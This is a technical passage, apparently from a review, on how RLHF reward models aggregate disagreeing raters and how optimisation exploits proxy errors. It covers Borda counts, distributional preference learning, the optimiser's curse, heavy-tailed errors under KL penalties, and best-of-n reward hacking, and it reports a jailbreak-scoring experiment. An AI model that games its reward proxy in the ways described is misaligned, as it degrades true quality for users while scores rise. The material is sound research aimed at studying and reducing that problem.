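For the 60% of raters who love a, the worths of a, b and c (10, 3 and 2) become percentiles of 83, 50 and 17. The gap of 7 between a and b now counts as much as the gap of 1 between b and c, and a's percentile would be the same if a were worth 1,000 to them. If there are many responses and their worth to a rater is normally distributed, a response one standard deviation above average is at the 84th percentile and one three standard deviations above is at the 99.9th, so tripling the advantage adds only 16 percentile points.

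This is why a Bradley-Terry score gives too little weight to the students who badly need advice about the Pell Grant, if the aim is to maximise total benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues add that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could do a lot of harm.

### Dependence on which pairs raters compare

The Borda count is an average over opponents, so it changes when the opponents change. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't match the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on how often each response appears in the training data. Suppose the model mispredicts response a's win rate against response c, but its errors cancel across all of a's opponents. If c appears more often, a's actual and predicted average win rates change by different amounts, so the errors no longer cancel and the scores must change.

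In the running example, a modest change in sampling can reverse the top two responses. If a language model generates all three equally often, b comes first because it does so well against c. If it generates c a quarter of the time and splits the rest evenly between a and b, then a and b tie at 0.5625. If c is any rarer, a comes first. So if a developer improves the language model to produce fewer weak responses like c and then collects new comparisons, the reward model could change its ranking of a and b even though no rater has changed their mind.

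Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often express one answer in many slightly different ways, and that the number of variants in the data can affect the scores. Suppose the data contain b, c and three paraphrases of a that raters like equally well. Each paraphrase now has a Borda count of 0.54 against 0.52 for b, so a wins. Removing exact copies wouldn't help, because the paraphrases are different texts.

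All of this assumes that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. If they instead match strong responses with other strong ones, for example, different responses face different opponents. A response that usually beats weak opponents may then score lower than one that wins half its comparisons with strong opponents, so scores no longer always follow average win rates.

### A least-squares fit to the log-odds

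The Borda theorem gives the order of the scores but not their values. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose preference probabilities are closest, in KL divergence, to the real ones. In general, no simple formula gives those closest probabilities.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found one for preferences that are close to evenly split. To a good approximation, the fit is then a weighted least-squares projection of the log-odds. That is, the scores minimise

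Σ w(a, b) · [s(a) − s(b) − ℓ(a, b)]²

where ℓ(a, b) is the log-odds that raters prefer a to b and w(a, b) is the share of comparisons that involve this pair. The weights make the dependence on sampling explicit. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the score of a response is simply its average log-odds against all the responses, including zero for itself. Near an even split, log-odds are about four times the amount by which a probability exceeds one half, so this average gives the same order as the Borda count.

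In the running example, the formula gives values of −0.33 for a and −1.46 for c, relative to b, while the exact fit gives −0.15 and −1.17. The formula's order is correct, but its values are rough because 90% is far from an even split.

Xing's own example has almost the same numbers but a different cause. Responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to all raters, so their values don't conflict. But raters have limited attention, and the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the difference between A and either of them. With one choice of parameters, 60% of raters pick A over B, 60% pick A over C and 88% pick B over C. The majority picks the better response in every pair, but the fitted scores rank B first.

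Comparisons alone can't show whether a population resembles Xing's example or ours. In Xing's example, more time or help would let raters notice why A is better, while in ours, more careful raters would still disagree. Xing also notes that an even split can mean either that two responses are equally good or that one has a serious flaw that is hard to spot, a distinction that matters for safety.

Xing also tested how much a single score per model loses on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The best least-squares fit left 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per model was correct. Sampling error alone would leave a share as large as 4.2% less than 1% of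 the time. In the running example, the unexplained share is 31%.

The loss in the Arena data is small, and the evidence for it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The votes also rank whole language models, averaged over many prompts and people. A single score could fit the responses to one divisive prompt much worse, and these data would not show it.

### Distributional preference learning

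Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model outputs a distribution of worth for each response. The distribution is meant to describe how worth varies with hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data, so it should stay wide for a controversial response no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

The first version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and assumes a normal distribution. When a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

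−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The fraction inside is the difference between the means, measured in standard deviations of the difference. If every response had the same spread, this would be close to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model itself as a special case of a model with a distribution for each response.

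The second version is categorical and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced values, ten of them between 0 and 1 in the experiments. The loss is the negative log of the probability that a value drawn from a's distribution exceeds one drawn from b's, with ties counted as half. This version can represent a response that some raters love and others hate, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak.

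The extra output lets the model fit the running example much better. In the normal version, if c has mean 0 and standard deviation 0, b has mean 1.28 and standard deviation 1, and a has mean 25.3 and standard deviation 100, the model predicts that 60% of raters prefer a to c, 90% prefer b to c and 59.5% prefer a to b. This fit is nearly perfect. The means rank a first, as the true means do, and the 5% quantiles rank c first, as the true 5% quantiles do. But multiplying the mean and standard deviation of a by ten would fit slightly better, so the fitted values are not reliable estimates of the true ones. No method can always recover the mean from comparisons, as explained earlier.

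Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested DPL on artificial data, in which the alternatives were numbers from 0 to 1. Each alternative below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number for everyone. Each alternative from 0.8 upwards had a utility of either twice its number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its mean utility still equalled its number. An ordinary fit closely followed the Borda count rather than the mean utility. The alternative at 0.9 has a mean utility of 0.9 but a Borda count of 0.5, the same as the alternative at 0.4. DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the alternatives above 0.8.

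They also use DPL to measure the amount of hidden context in a dataset:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²])

The first term is the variance of mean worth across responses, and the second is the average variance within a response. An r² of 1 means the response explains all the variation in worth. With the true values from the running example, the variance of the means is about 3.0 and the average variance within a response is 8.1, so r² is 0.27 and hidden context accounts for the other 73% of the variation.

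Both losses treat the worth of a and the worth of b as independent draws, as if a different rater had judged each response. This assumption is hard to defend because one rater judges both. Suppose the data include a copy of response a with a spelling mistake, and every rater slightly prefers the original. Independent draws from the true distributions would often pair a rater who hates the original with one who loves the copy, and would predict that only 76% prefer the original. To fit the unanimous choices, training has to shrink the spread of a or move the two means far apart, and either change misrepresents how divisive a is. The synthetic test didn't expose this problem because the wide distributions were still the easiest way to explain most comparisons.

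### The jailbreak experiment

The jailbreak results in an earlier section come from reward models trained on HH-RLHF. At first the hidden context had little effect. Prompts in the harmlessness half of the dataset were mostly attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the reward model could predict from the prompt which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore took a random half of the comparisons and had GPT-3.5 relabel them by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human rater, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time.

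They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B into several reward models. They then used each model to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful response in each pair. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with human raters about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Score used | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
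|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL | Both | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement over the ordinary model came entirely from ranking responses by the quantile. When they ranked responses by the mean instead, both DPL models chose the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did.

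A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt often scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its score distribution is wide and its low quantile is poor. A refusal is less divisive. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for an article on how to cut down a stop sign. The normal-distribution version gave the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal, but also a larger variance and a lower 1% quantile.

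Across only 187 pairs, the categorical version made 22 fewer harmful choices. The normal version made 9 fewer, which could easily be chance. The r² values are also more useful for comparing datasets than as absolute measurements. For the normal version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combination. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected more hidden context in the combined data, but their estimates of the amount differed widely on the same labels.

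Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models. They showed that a low quantile can sort existing responses better, but a chatbot optimised against that quantile might learn to produce harmful responses to which DPL wrongly gives a narrow distribution. Their relabelling also made the conflict between the two standards stronger than in the original data. Developers who know which instructions each rater followed can take the more direct approach of training separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and choosing how to combine them. DPL is most useful when nobody recorded the context, for example because raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

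### Later models of disagreement

Later researchers have tried richer distributions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' judgements often form clusters or opposing camps instead of varying slightly around an average. Its reward models can output distributions with several peaks, and did so more often for HelpSteer2 responses whose human ratings disagreed more. This is a better check than DPL's jailbreak test, because it compares the predicted distributions with real ratings of the same responses.

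Pairwise comparisons can't always reveal how such camps rank the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in a proof about voting rules. In one population, half the raters rank three responses b, a, c and the other half rank them c, a, b. In another, half rank them a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pairwise comparison is evenly split in both populations, so no amount of pairwise data from anonymous raters could tell them apart, even though a is everyone's second choice in the first and b is everyone's second choice in the second.

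This limits which voting rules a developer can apply. Given the share of raters who prefer each response in every pair, a developer can compute the Borda count or the Copeland ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points for each place in a rater's ranking, only the Borda count and rules equivalent to it can be computed from these shares. A rule that gave extra points for first place, for example, would need fuller rankings.

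*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of rater types, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the prior question of whether a split reflects lasting differences between raters, near-ties hidden by a forced choice, or both.

Data other than choices, such as response times, can help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons of which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, because people were slower when the bars were nearly tied. Judging bars is much simpler than judging chatbot responses, but annotation platforms usually record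 response times already, so developers could test this at little expense.

A model can represent disagreement with several scores instead of one distribution. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) take about 550,000 pairs of responses and, for each pair, subtract a language model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most, and treat each direction as a separate reward score. For a new user, they weight each score by e^(−L), where L is its logistic loss on a few of that user's comparisons, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

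Some of these scores captured qualities that a single score missed. With a small reward model, a single score ranked the more humorous response higher 69% of the time, while the best of the top 100 directions did so 96% of the time. But Luo and colleagues chose the best direction using the same test results, and some categories had little more than 80 examples, so part of that gain is luck. Overall accuracy on RewardBench was almost the same, at 73.5% for the best direction and 73.3% for the single score. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) surveys similar methods, including models that sort raters into hidden types. All of them avoid some of the averaging that leads to the Borda count, but developers who want one chatbot for everybody still have to decide how to combine the groups.

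Munos and colleagues replace the single score with a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. This model can fit every pair correctly, even when preferences form a cycle, and its target doesn't depend on how often each pair appears. They then train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of responding that raters prefer to any alternative at least half the time. In the running example, the equilibrium is always to produce a, which beats both b and c with 60% support. For the three raters whose preferences form a cycle, it is to produce each response a third of the time. This method removes the errors caused by fitting preferences with one score per response, but it still doesn't account for how strongly raters prefer one response to another, and the 40% of raters who get nothing from a are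 outvoted.

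## How the statistic shapes over-optimisation in theory

Over-optimisation requires a difference between the proxy and the target, and a reward model can introduce one in two ways. If the designers want responses with a high mean worth to raters, even a perfect estimate of the median leaves a difference, which we can call the statistic gap. A model trained with squared loss on a few thousand ratings estimates the right quantity with some error, which we can call the estimation gap. If the score and the target are on the same scale, the gaps add up:

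score − target = (score − statistic the loss picks out) + (statistic the loss picks out − target)

More data shrinks the first bracket and leaves the second unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) similarly distinguishes requirements that an evaluation omits from those it measures incorrectly.

### A response that harms one rater in ten

Consider a risky response worth +5 to 90% of raters and −100 to the other 10%, and a safe response worth +1 to everyone.

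| Statistic | Risky response | Safe response | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean worth | −5.5 | 1 | Safe |
| Median worth | 5 | 1 | Risky |
| Share of raters who prefer it | 90% | 10% | Risky |
| 5% quantile of worth | −100 | 1 | Safe |

The 5% quantile ranks the safe response first only because the harm affects more than 5% of raters. If it affected 4%, the risky response would have a 5% quantile of 5 and would rank first, although its mean of 0.8 would still be below the safe response's.

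Such responses may be rare in what a language model normally writes. Suppose 99% of its responses are ordinary, each worth the same to every rater, with values spread evenly from 0 to 4, and the other 1% are risky. In an audit of random pairs, the median and the mean would rank the same response higher about 98% of the time. But the median ranks every risky response above every ordinary one, so best-of-n selection by the median picks a risky response whenever the sample contains one.

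| Responses drawn | Chance that the median picks a risky response | Mean worth if the median chooses | Mean worth if the mean chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 6% | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 63% | −2.0 | 4.0 |

The reward model estimates the median exactly for every response here, so the whole decline comes from the gap between the median and the mean. The procedure does not search for harmful responses, but as Wahi points out, keeping the outputs with high scores is enough to make a rare scoring error common. Reinforcement learning can also make the errors larger. If the language model learns to write responses that 90% of raters score one point higher and the other 10% score 50 points lower, the median rises by 1 while the mean falls by 4.1.

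A gap between the statistic a reward model estimates and the intended one doesn't harm best-of-n if it leaves the order of the responses unchanged. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The median would also be safe if every response had the same pattern of disagreement around its mean, because the median would then differ from the mean by the same amount for every response.

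### Calibration under selection

The estimation gap causes a different problem, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours overestimates. Smith and Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment*, illustrate it with options that are all worth 0 and estimates that are correct on average. The higher of two estimates exceeds the true value by an average of 56% of the estimates' standard deviation, and the highest of 15 by 174%. They prove that unbiased estimates lead to disappointment on average, whatever the distributions, if there is some chance of choosing the wrong option. In data on 5,610 decisions about transport projects, they attribute only about 24% of the $2.77 billion in cost overruns to biased estimates, and the rest to selection.

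These estimates are unbiased in the sense that options with a true worth of v have an average estimate of v. This no longer holds once options are selected by their estimates. A conditional mean has the reverse property, that responses with a score of s have an average true worth of s, and this still holds after selection by score.

Suppose the score r is a response's true mean worth given everything the model can detect about it. Best-of-n draws n responses independently and chooses one using only their scores. Given what the model can detect about all n, each response's expected worth equals its score, including the one with the highest score. The chosen response's average worth therefore equals its average score.

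Suppose true worth has a standard normal distribution across responses, and each rating adds independent standard normal noise. A developer collects one rating for each of 100 responses and keeps the response with the highest rating. The winner's rating averages about 3.5, but its true worth averages only about 1.8, because half of the variation in ratings is noise. If the developer trained a model with squared loss to predict a second rating from the first, the model would learn to halve the first rating. The same response would win, but its score would average about 1.8, matching its average true worth.

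*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a more general version for choosing between candidate changes to an AI system. The winner's true advantage over the average candidate is a fixed share of its measured advantage, and this share is one half when true differences and noise have equal variance. The paper also shows that the problem can arise with a single candidate if developers accept it only when it looks like an improvement. If a change lowers performance by e and the noise has standard deviation e, the accepted measurements overstate its effect by about 1.53e on average, so a harmful change looks like a gain of about 0.53e.

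Shrinking the scores can also change which response ranks highest if some scores are noisier than others. With the same distribution of true worth, a rating of 2 with a noise variance of 1 implies a mean worth of 1, while a rating of 3 with a noise variance of 4 implies only 0.6. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* summarises Smith and Winkler's remedy of combining each estimate with a prior distribution of true values and choosing the option with the highest resulting mean. Commenters on the post object that it may be unclear which prior to use. A reward model trained with squared loss learns a prior from its data, so the quality of its correction depends on the quality of those data.

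A median does not have this property in general. The risky response has a median of 5 but a mean of −5.5. If the reward model estimates the median perfectly, at most half of the raters value the selected response above its score, and at most half value it below.

A probability of preference is the mean of a 0-or-1 label, so averaging it over the selected responses correctly predicts their average win rate. Averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability generally gives a different answer. If half the selected responses beat a reference 50% of the time and half beat it 99% of the time, their average win rate is 74.5%. Their log-odds are 0 and 4.6, and applying σ to the average of 2.3 gives 91%.

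### Where calibration breaks down

The calibration result assumes that the mean is well estimated and that responses resemble the training data, and optimisation makes both assumptions less likely to hold. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how, in data-driven decisions in general, optimisation can systematically exploit the errors of a model that is highly accurate on its training data.

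*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a straight-line model predicts a treatment's outcome from its level, using data from randomly assigned levels between 0 and 1. Choosing the level with the best predicted outcome gives level 1, where the actual outcome is zero. The model's average error can still be small, because level 1 is in a part of the range where the model is much less accurate than usual. The result holds even when the model passes checks of accuracy, stability and calibration, and when the developers evaluate it on a held-out part of their sample.

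In theory, neither best-of-n nor the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective changes the mix of responses that share a prompt and a score. If the scores were calibrated for that prompt before optimisation, they remain calibrated afterwards. Real training also changes this mix, because an update that makes one response more likely affects how the model writes others. The model may then start to produce high-scoring responses of a kind that was almost absent from the training data.

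*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes this effect in a bound on the total error. The bound's reward-shift term covers both the reward model's original error and the extra error on responses from the changed language model. The other terms come from finite samples and from clipping the estimated KL penalty.

Some researchers accept scores that are too low to avoid scores that are too high. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that language models trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas the penalty helped considerably with an ordinary reward model. A pessimistic score is no longer a calibrated mean, but optimisation is less likely to exploit its errors.

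### When the scale of the score matters

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves its choices unchanged. The KL-penalised optimum also depends on the size of the scores, because it multiplies each response's starting probability by the factor e^(r/β).

Suppose β = 1 and the score r describes a response's chance of beating a fixed reference response. If r is the log-odds of winning, the weight e^r equals the odds, so raising the chance from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the weight by 99/9 = 11. If r is the probability itself, the same improvement multiplies the weight by e^0.09, or about 1.09.

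A smaller β can't make the two scores equivalent. With log-odds and β = 1, moving from a 0.5 to a 0.9 chance multiplies the weight by 9. A probability score gives the same factor if β is about 0.18, but moving from 0.9 to 0.99 then multiplies the weight by only 1.6. With a probability score, the ratio of any two responses' multipliers also never exceeds e^(1/β), whereas with log-odds the ratio has no limit because log-odds are unbounded.

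One argument for log-odds is that they give a large reward for winning over the last few dissenters, who may be the people a response would harm. But the reward is the same whether those people face a catastrophe or slightly dislike the wording. Log-odds also amplify differences that are hard to measure. A response that beats the reference 99.9% of the time has ten times the weight of one that beats it 99% of the time. The stronger response has a 90% chance of winning all of 100 comparisons and the weaker one has a 37% chance, so winning all 100 does little to distinguish them.

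Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of scale by stretching a reward model's scores without changing their order. They raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. Best-of-n would still choose the same responses, but they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty and β = 1. They used a stronger reward model to measure true quality. With the stretched scores, measured quality rose at first and then collapsed, even as the training score generally continued to increase.

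Stretching makes extreme scores more influential, which was the purpose of the experiment, but it also makes the penalty small relative to those scores. Because β stayed at 1, the results don't separate the two effects.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can protect against errors in the score. They write the proxy U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. They call the outcome catastrophic when the proxy becomes arbitrarily high while true utility is no better than before optimisation.

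The statistic's effect on over-optimisation depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Power-law and log-normal distributions have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some other model has an average proxy reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as we like. They pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t. Those rewards all exceed t, so this adds about c or more to the average. The main part of the KL divergence is c/t times the logarithm of how many times more likely those rewards have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm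 grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

The table shows this construction for three tails, with c = 10. Each entry is the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by about 10 or more.

| Chance of a reward above x | 1% of responses above 1,000 | 0.001% of responses above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, x^(−3) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, e^(−x) | 9.9 | 10.0 |
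| Normal | About 5,000 | About 5,000,000 |

With the power law, the developer sees a model that behaves almost exactly like the original but has a much higher average score. All the gain comes from one response in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can implement such a change, because it controls the probability of every complete response and the reward depends only on the complete response. If true utility has a light tail, a KL divergence near zero also keeps average utility near or below its starting level, despite the higher score.

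These results don't require the error to be independent of true utility, but they only prove that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on training, and think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. Suppose a system can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the error and how extreme the exploits are. Once the score is large, giving up quality raises it more than exploiting the error less often does, so Kwa and colleagues expect true utility to fall towards its starting level.

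### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and true utility are both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average true utility without limit. In their discussion, they add that error and utility must be independent. In that case, because e^(U/β) equals e^(X/β) times e^(V/β), true utility has the same distribution as if the developer had optimised it directly. The error uses up some of the KL divergence without reducing utility.

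The result also holds only when the tails are lighter than exponential. Suppose the error has the exponential tail e^(−x) and true utility is standard normal. Average utility at the optimum is then 1/β, and the optimum exists only for β above 1. As β approaches 1, the proxy reward grows without limit but average utility never exceeds 1.

They find the same contrast when they model optimisation as keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and light-tailed, under a slightly stronger condition on its tail, average utility grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and heavy-tailed, again under a slightly stronger condition, and utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, average utility returns to its starting value. This is because a very high proxy reward then most likely comes from an extreme error combined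 with ordinary utility.

The assumption that error is independent of utility is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but nearly all of the highest proxy rewards come from responses in the middle range, because only those can have large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average utility as 0, and a direct calculation gives 1, but in either case average utility stops growing as the proxy reward increases.

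This plausibly describes a reward model that judges some kinds of response more reliably than others. Independence also fails for the risky response if we treat the median as a proxy for the mean, because the error of 10.5 occurs where the mean is low.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat were approximately normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the evidence was ambiguous on whether they were heavy-tailed in the technical sense.

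They also used an automated search for token sequences with high Starling scores, because random samples rarely contain extreme values. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's usual responses, and the chatbot's probability of producing it was about e^(−1340). Exploiting this sequence would be a very inefficient way to raise the score, because a system that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. By the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which Wahi quotes as an upper bound, best-of-n needs about 1.7 million samples to reach the same divergence.

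These measurements suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the tail of the score is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had already measured over-optimisation in experiments, though it should not occur if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think it most likely occurred because the errors depend on true utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does.

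The choice of statistic also affects the tail of the reward distribution. Mean ratings on a bounded scale and probabilities of preference can't have a heavy tail, provided the network's output stays within the same limits, whereas log-odds can be arbitrarily large. If the starting model's responses have probabilities of beating a reference that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the log-odds exceed x is 1/(1 + e^x), which is an exponential tail. For β of 1 or below, the KL-penalised objective would then have no maximum, because moving probability to ever rarer, higher-scoring responses would keep raising it. A real network's largest score limits the objective, but that score partly reflects how long training ran.

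Developers can remove a heavy tail by clipping rewards to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can cause new problems when the true reward is heavy-tailed. An automated stock trader, for example, would no longer account for huge gains or losses. The effect also depends on what the developer clips. Clipping each rater's judgement to between −10 and 10 before taking the mean raises the risky response's score from −5.5 to 3.5, above the safe one's. Clipping the finished scores to the same range changes neither score.

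### Replacing the KL penalty

In reply to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of π/π_ref, while Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref. A few responses that become vastly more likely can therefore dominate the Rényi divergence. For the power law in the earlier table, it rises from 11.5 in the first column to 18.4 in the second, while KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003.

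Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward when tails fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to constants. This includes heavy tails, for which θ is below 1. At the optimum for order 2, a response's weight is proportional to its score minus a threshold, or zero if the score is below that threshold. With log-odds scores and a threshold of 0, raising the chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply the weight by 2.1, compared with 11 under a KL penalty.

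In the experiments with stretched scores, Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 avoided the collapse in measured quality. Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so with β fixed at 1 these penalties were also stronger than the KL penalty. A comparison at equal strength would better show whether the penalty's shape, rather than its strength, explains the result.

They also prove that the proxy reward from best-of-n grows no faster than roughly (log n)^(1/θ), so a moderate n can't produce the unlimited rewards that a KL penalty allows. But both theorems limit only the proxy, so they don't guarantee that true utility rises. They also don't address the statistic gap, because a median score would still give the risky response more weight than the safe one under a Rényi penalty.

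### When true reward turns only once

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how average true reward changes as n increases in best-of-n. They replace each proxy score with its rank u among the starting model's responses, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The rank of the response that best-of-n selects has density n·u^(n−1), so ranks near 1 become more likely as n increases.

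They prove that, for any bounded true reward, the average either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline steadily. Because steady improvement is possible, the theorem does not imply that every imperfect proxy leads to over-optimisation, although they call the result the inevitability of reward hacking.

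The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward at rank u is

1.08u − 1.92u² + u³

which is bounded and never negative. Its average under best-of-n is 0.150 at n = 1, 0.160 at n = 2, 0.151 at n = 10 and 0.158 at n = 100, so it turns twice. The proof relies on a mathematical result about averaging a fixed function, but applies it to a function that itself changes with n.

A narrower version does hold for best-of-n. If true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises, then average true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. This follows because averaging with these densities can't increase the number of times a curve crosses any given level. True reward crosses each level at most twice under this condition, so the average does too and can't change direction more than once. The counterexample fails the condition because its true reward rises, falls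 and rises again.

The earlier example with the risky responses meets the condition. When we rank responses by median worth, mean worth rises from 0 to 4 across the ordinary responses, then drops to −5.5 for the top 1%. The average under best-of-n therefore has one peak, at n = 6. The location of the peak depends on where the proxy stops working. In a smooth example where true reward at rank u is u^10 − u^40, true reward is highest at a rank of about 0.955. Its average under best-of-n is 0.07 at n = 1, peaks at 0.33 at n = 20, and falls to 0.03 at n = 1,000.

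This analysis depends only on the order of the scores, so estimating log-odds gives the same curve as estimating the corresponding probability. Estimating the mean and estimating the median can give different curves, with peaks at different values of n.

Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to justify HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the turning point from a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. To use it, developers need an independent measure of quality, such as a more expensive reward model. They should also measure quality over a wide range of n instead of stopping at the first decline. If the first coefficient in the counterexample were 1.09 instead of 1.08, average true reward would still peak near n = 2 and then fall, but it would eventually rise above that peak.

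## Experiments on over-optimisation and the training loss

To observe over-optimisation, researchers have to measure the target for thousands of responses at every level of optimisation, which is expensive if people judge them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people, and later teams have copied this design. Gao and colleagues kept the training loss fixed. Other researchers have since changed it or transformed the scores, though usually for reasons other than to choose which statistic the reward model estimates.

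### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the true quality of responses. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score of its responses.

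The labels were hard: the response with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred, however small the difference. As with unanimous raters, the size of the scores then depends partly on the training run. To make the proxies comparable after the experiments, Gao and colleagues shifted each proxy's scores so that the starting model's responses averaged zero, then rescaled them to fit soft labels that reflected the gold model's confidence. Rescaling can't change which response best-of-n selects. Gao and colleagues expected it to have little effect on reinforcement learning either, because their optimiser adapts to the size of the loss and most of their runs had no KL penalty to weigh against the score.

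Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, relative to its starting value, closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n: d(α − γd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − γ log d)

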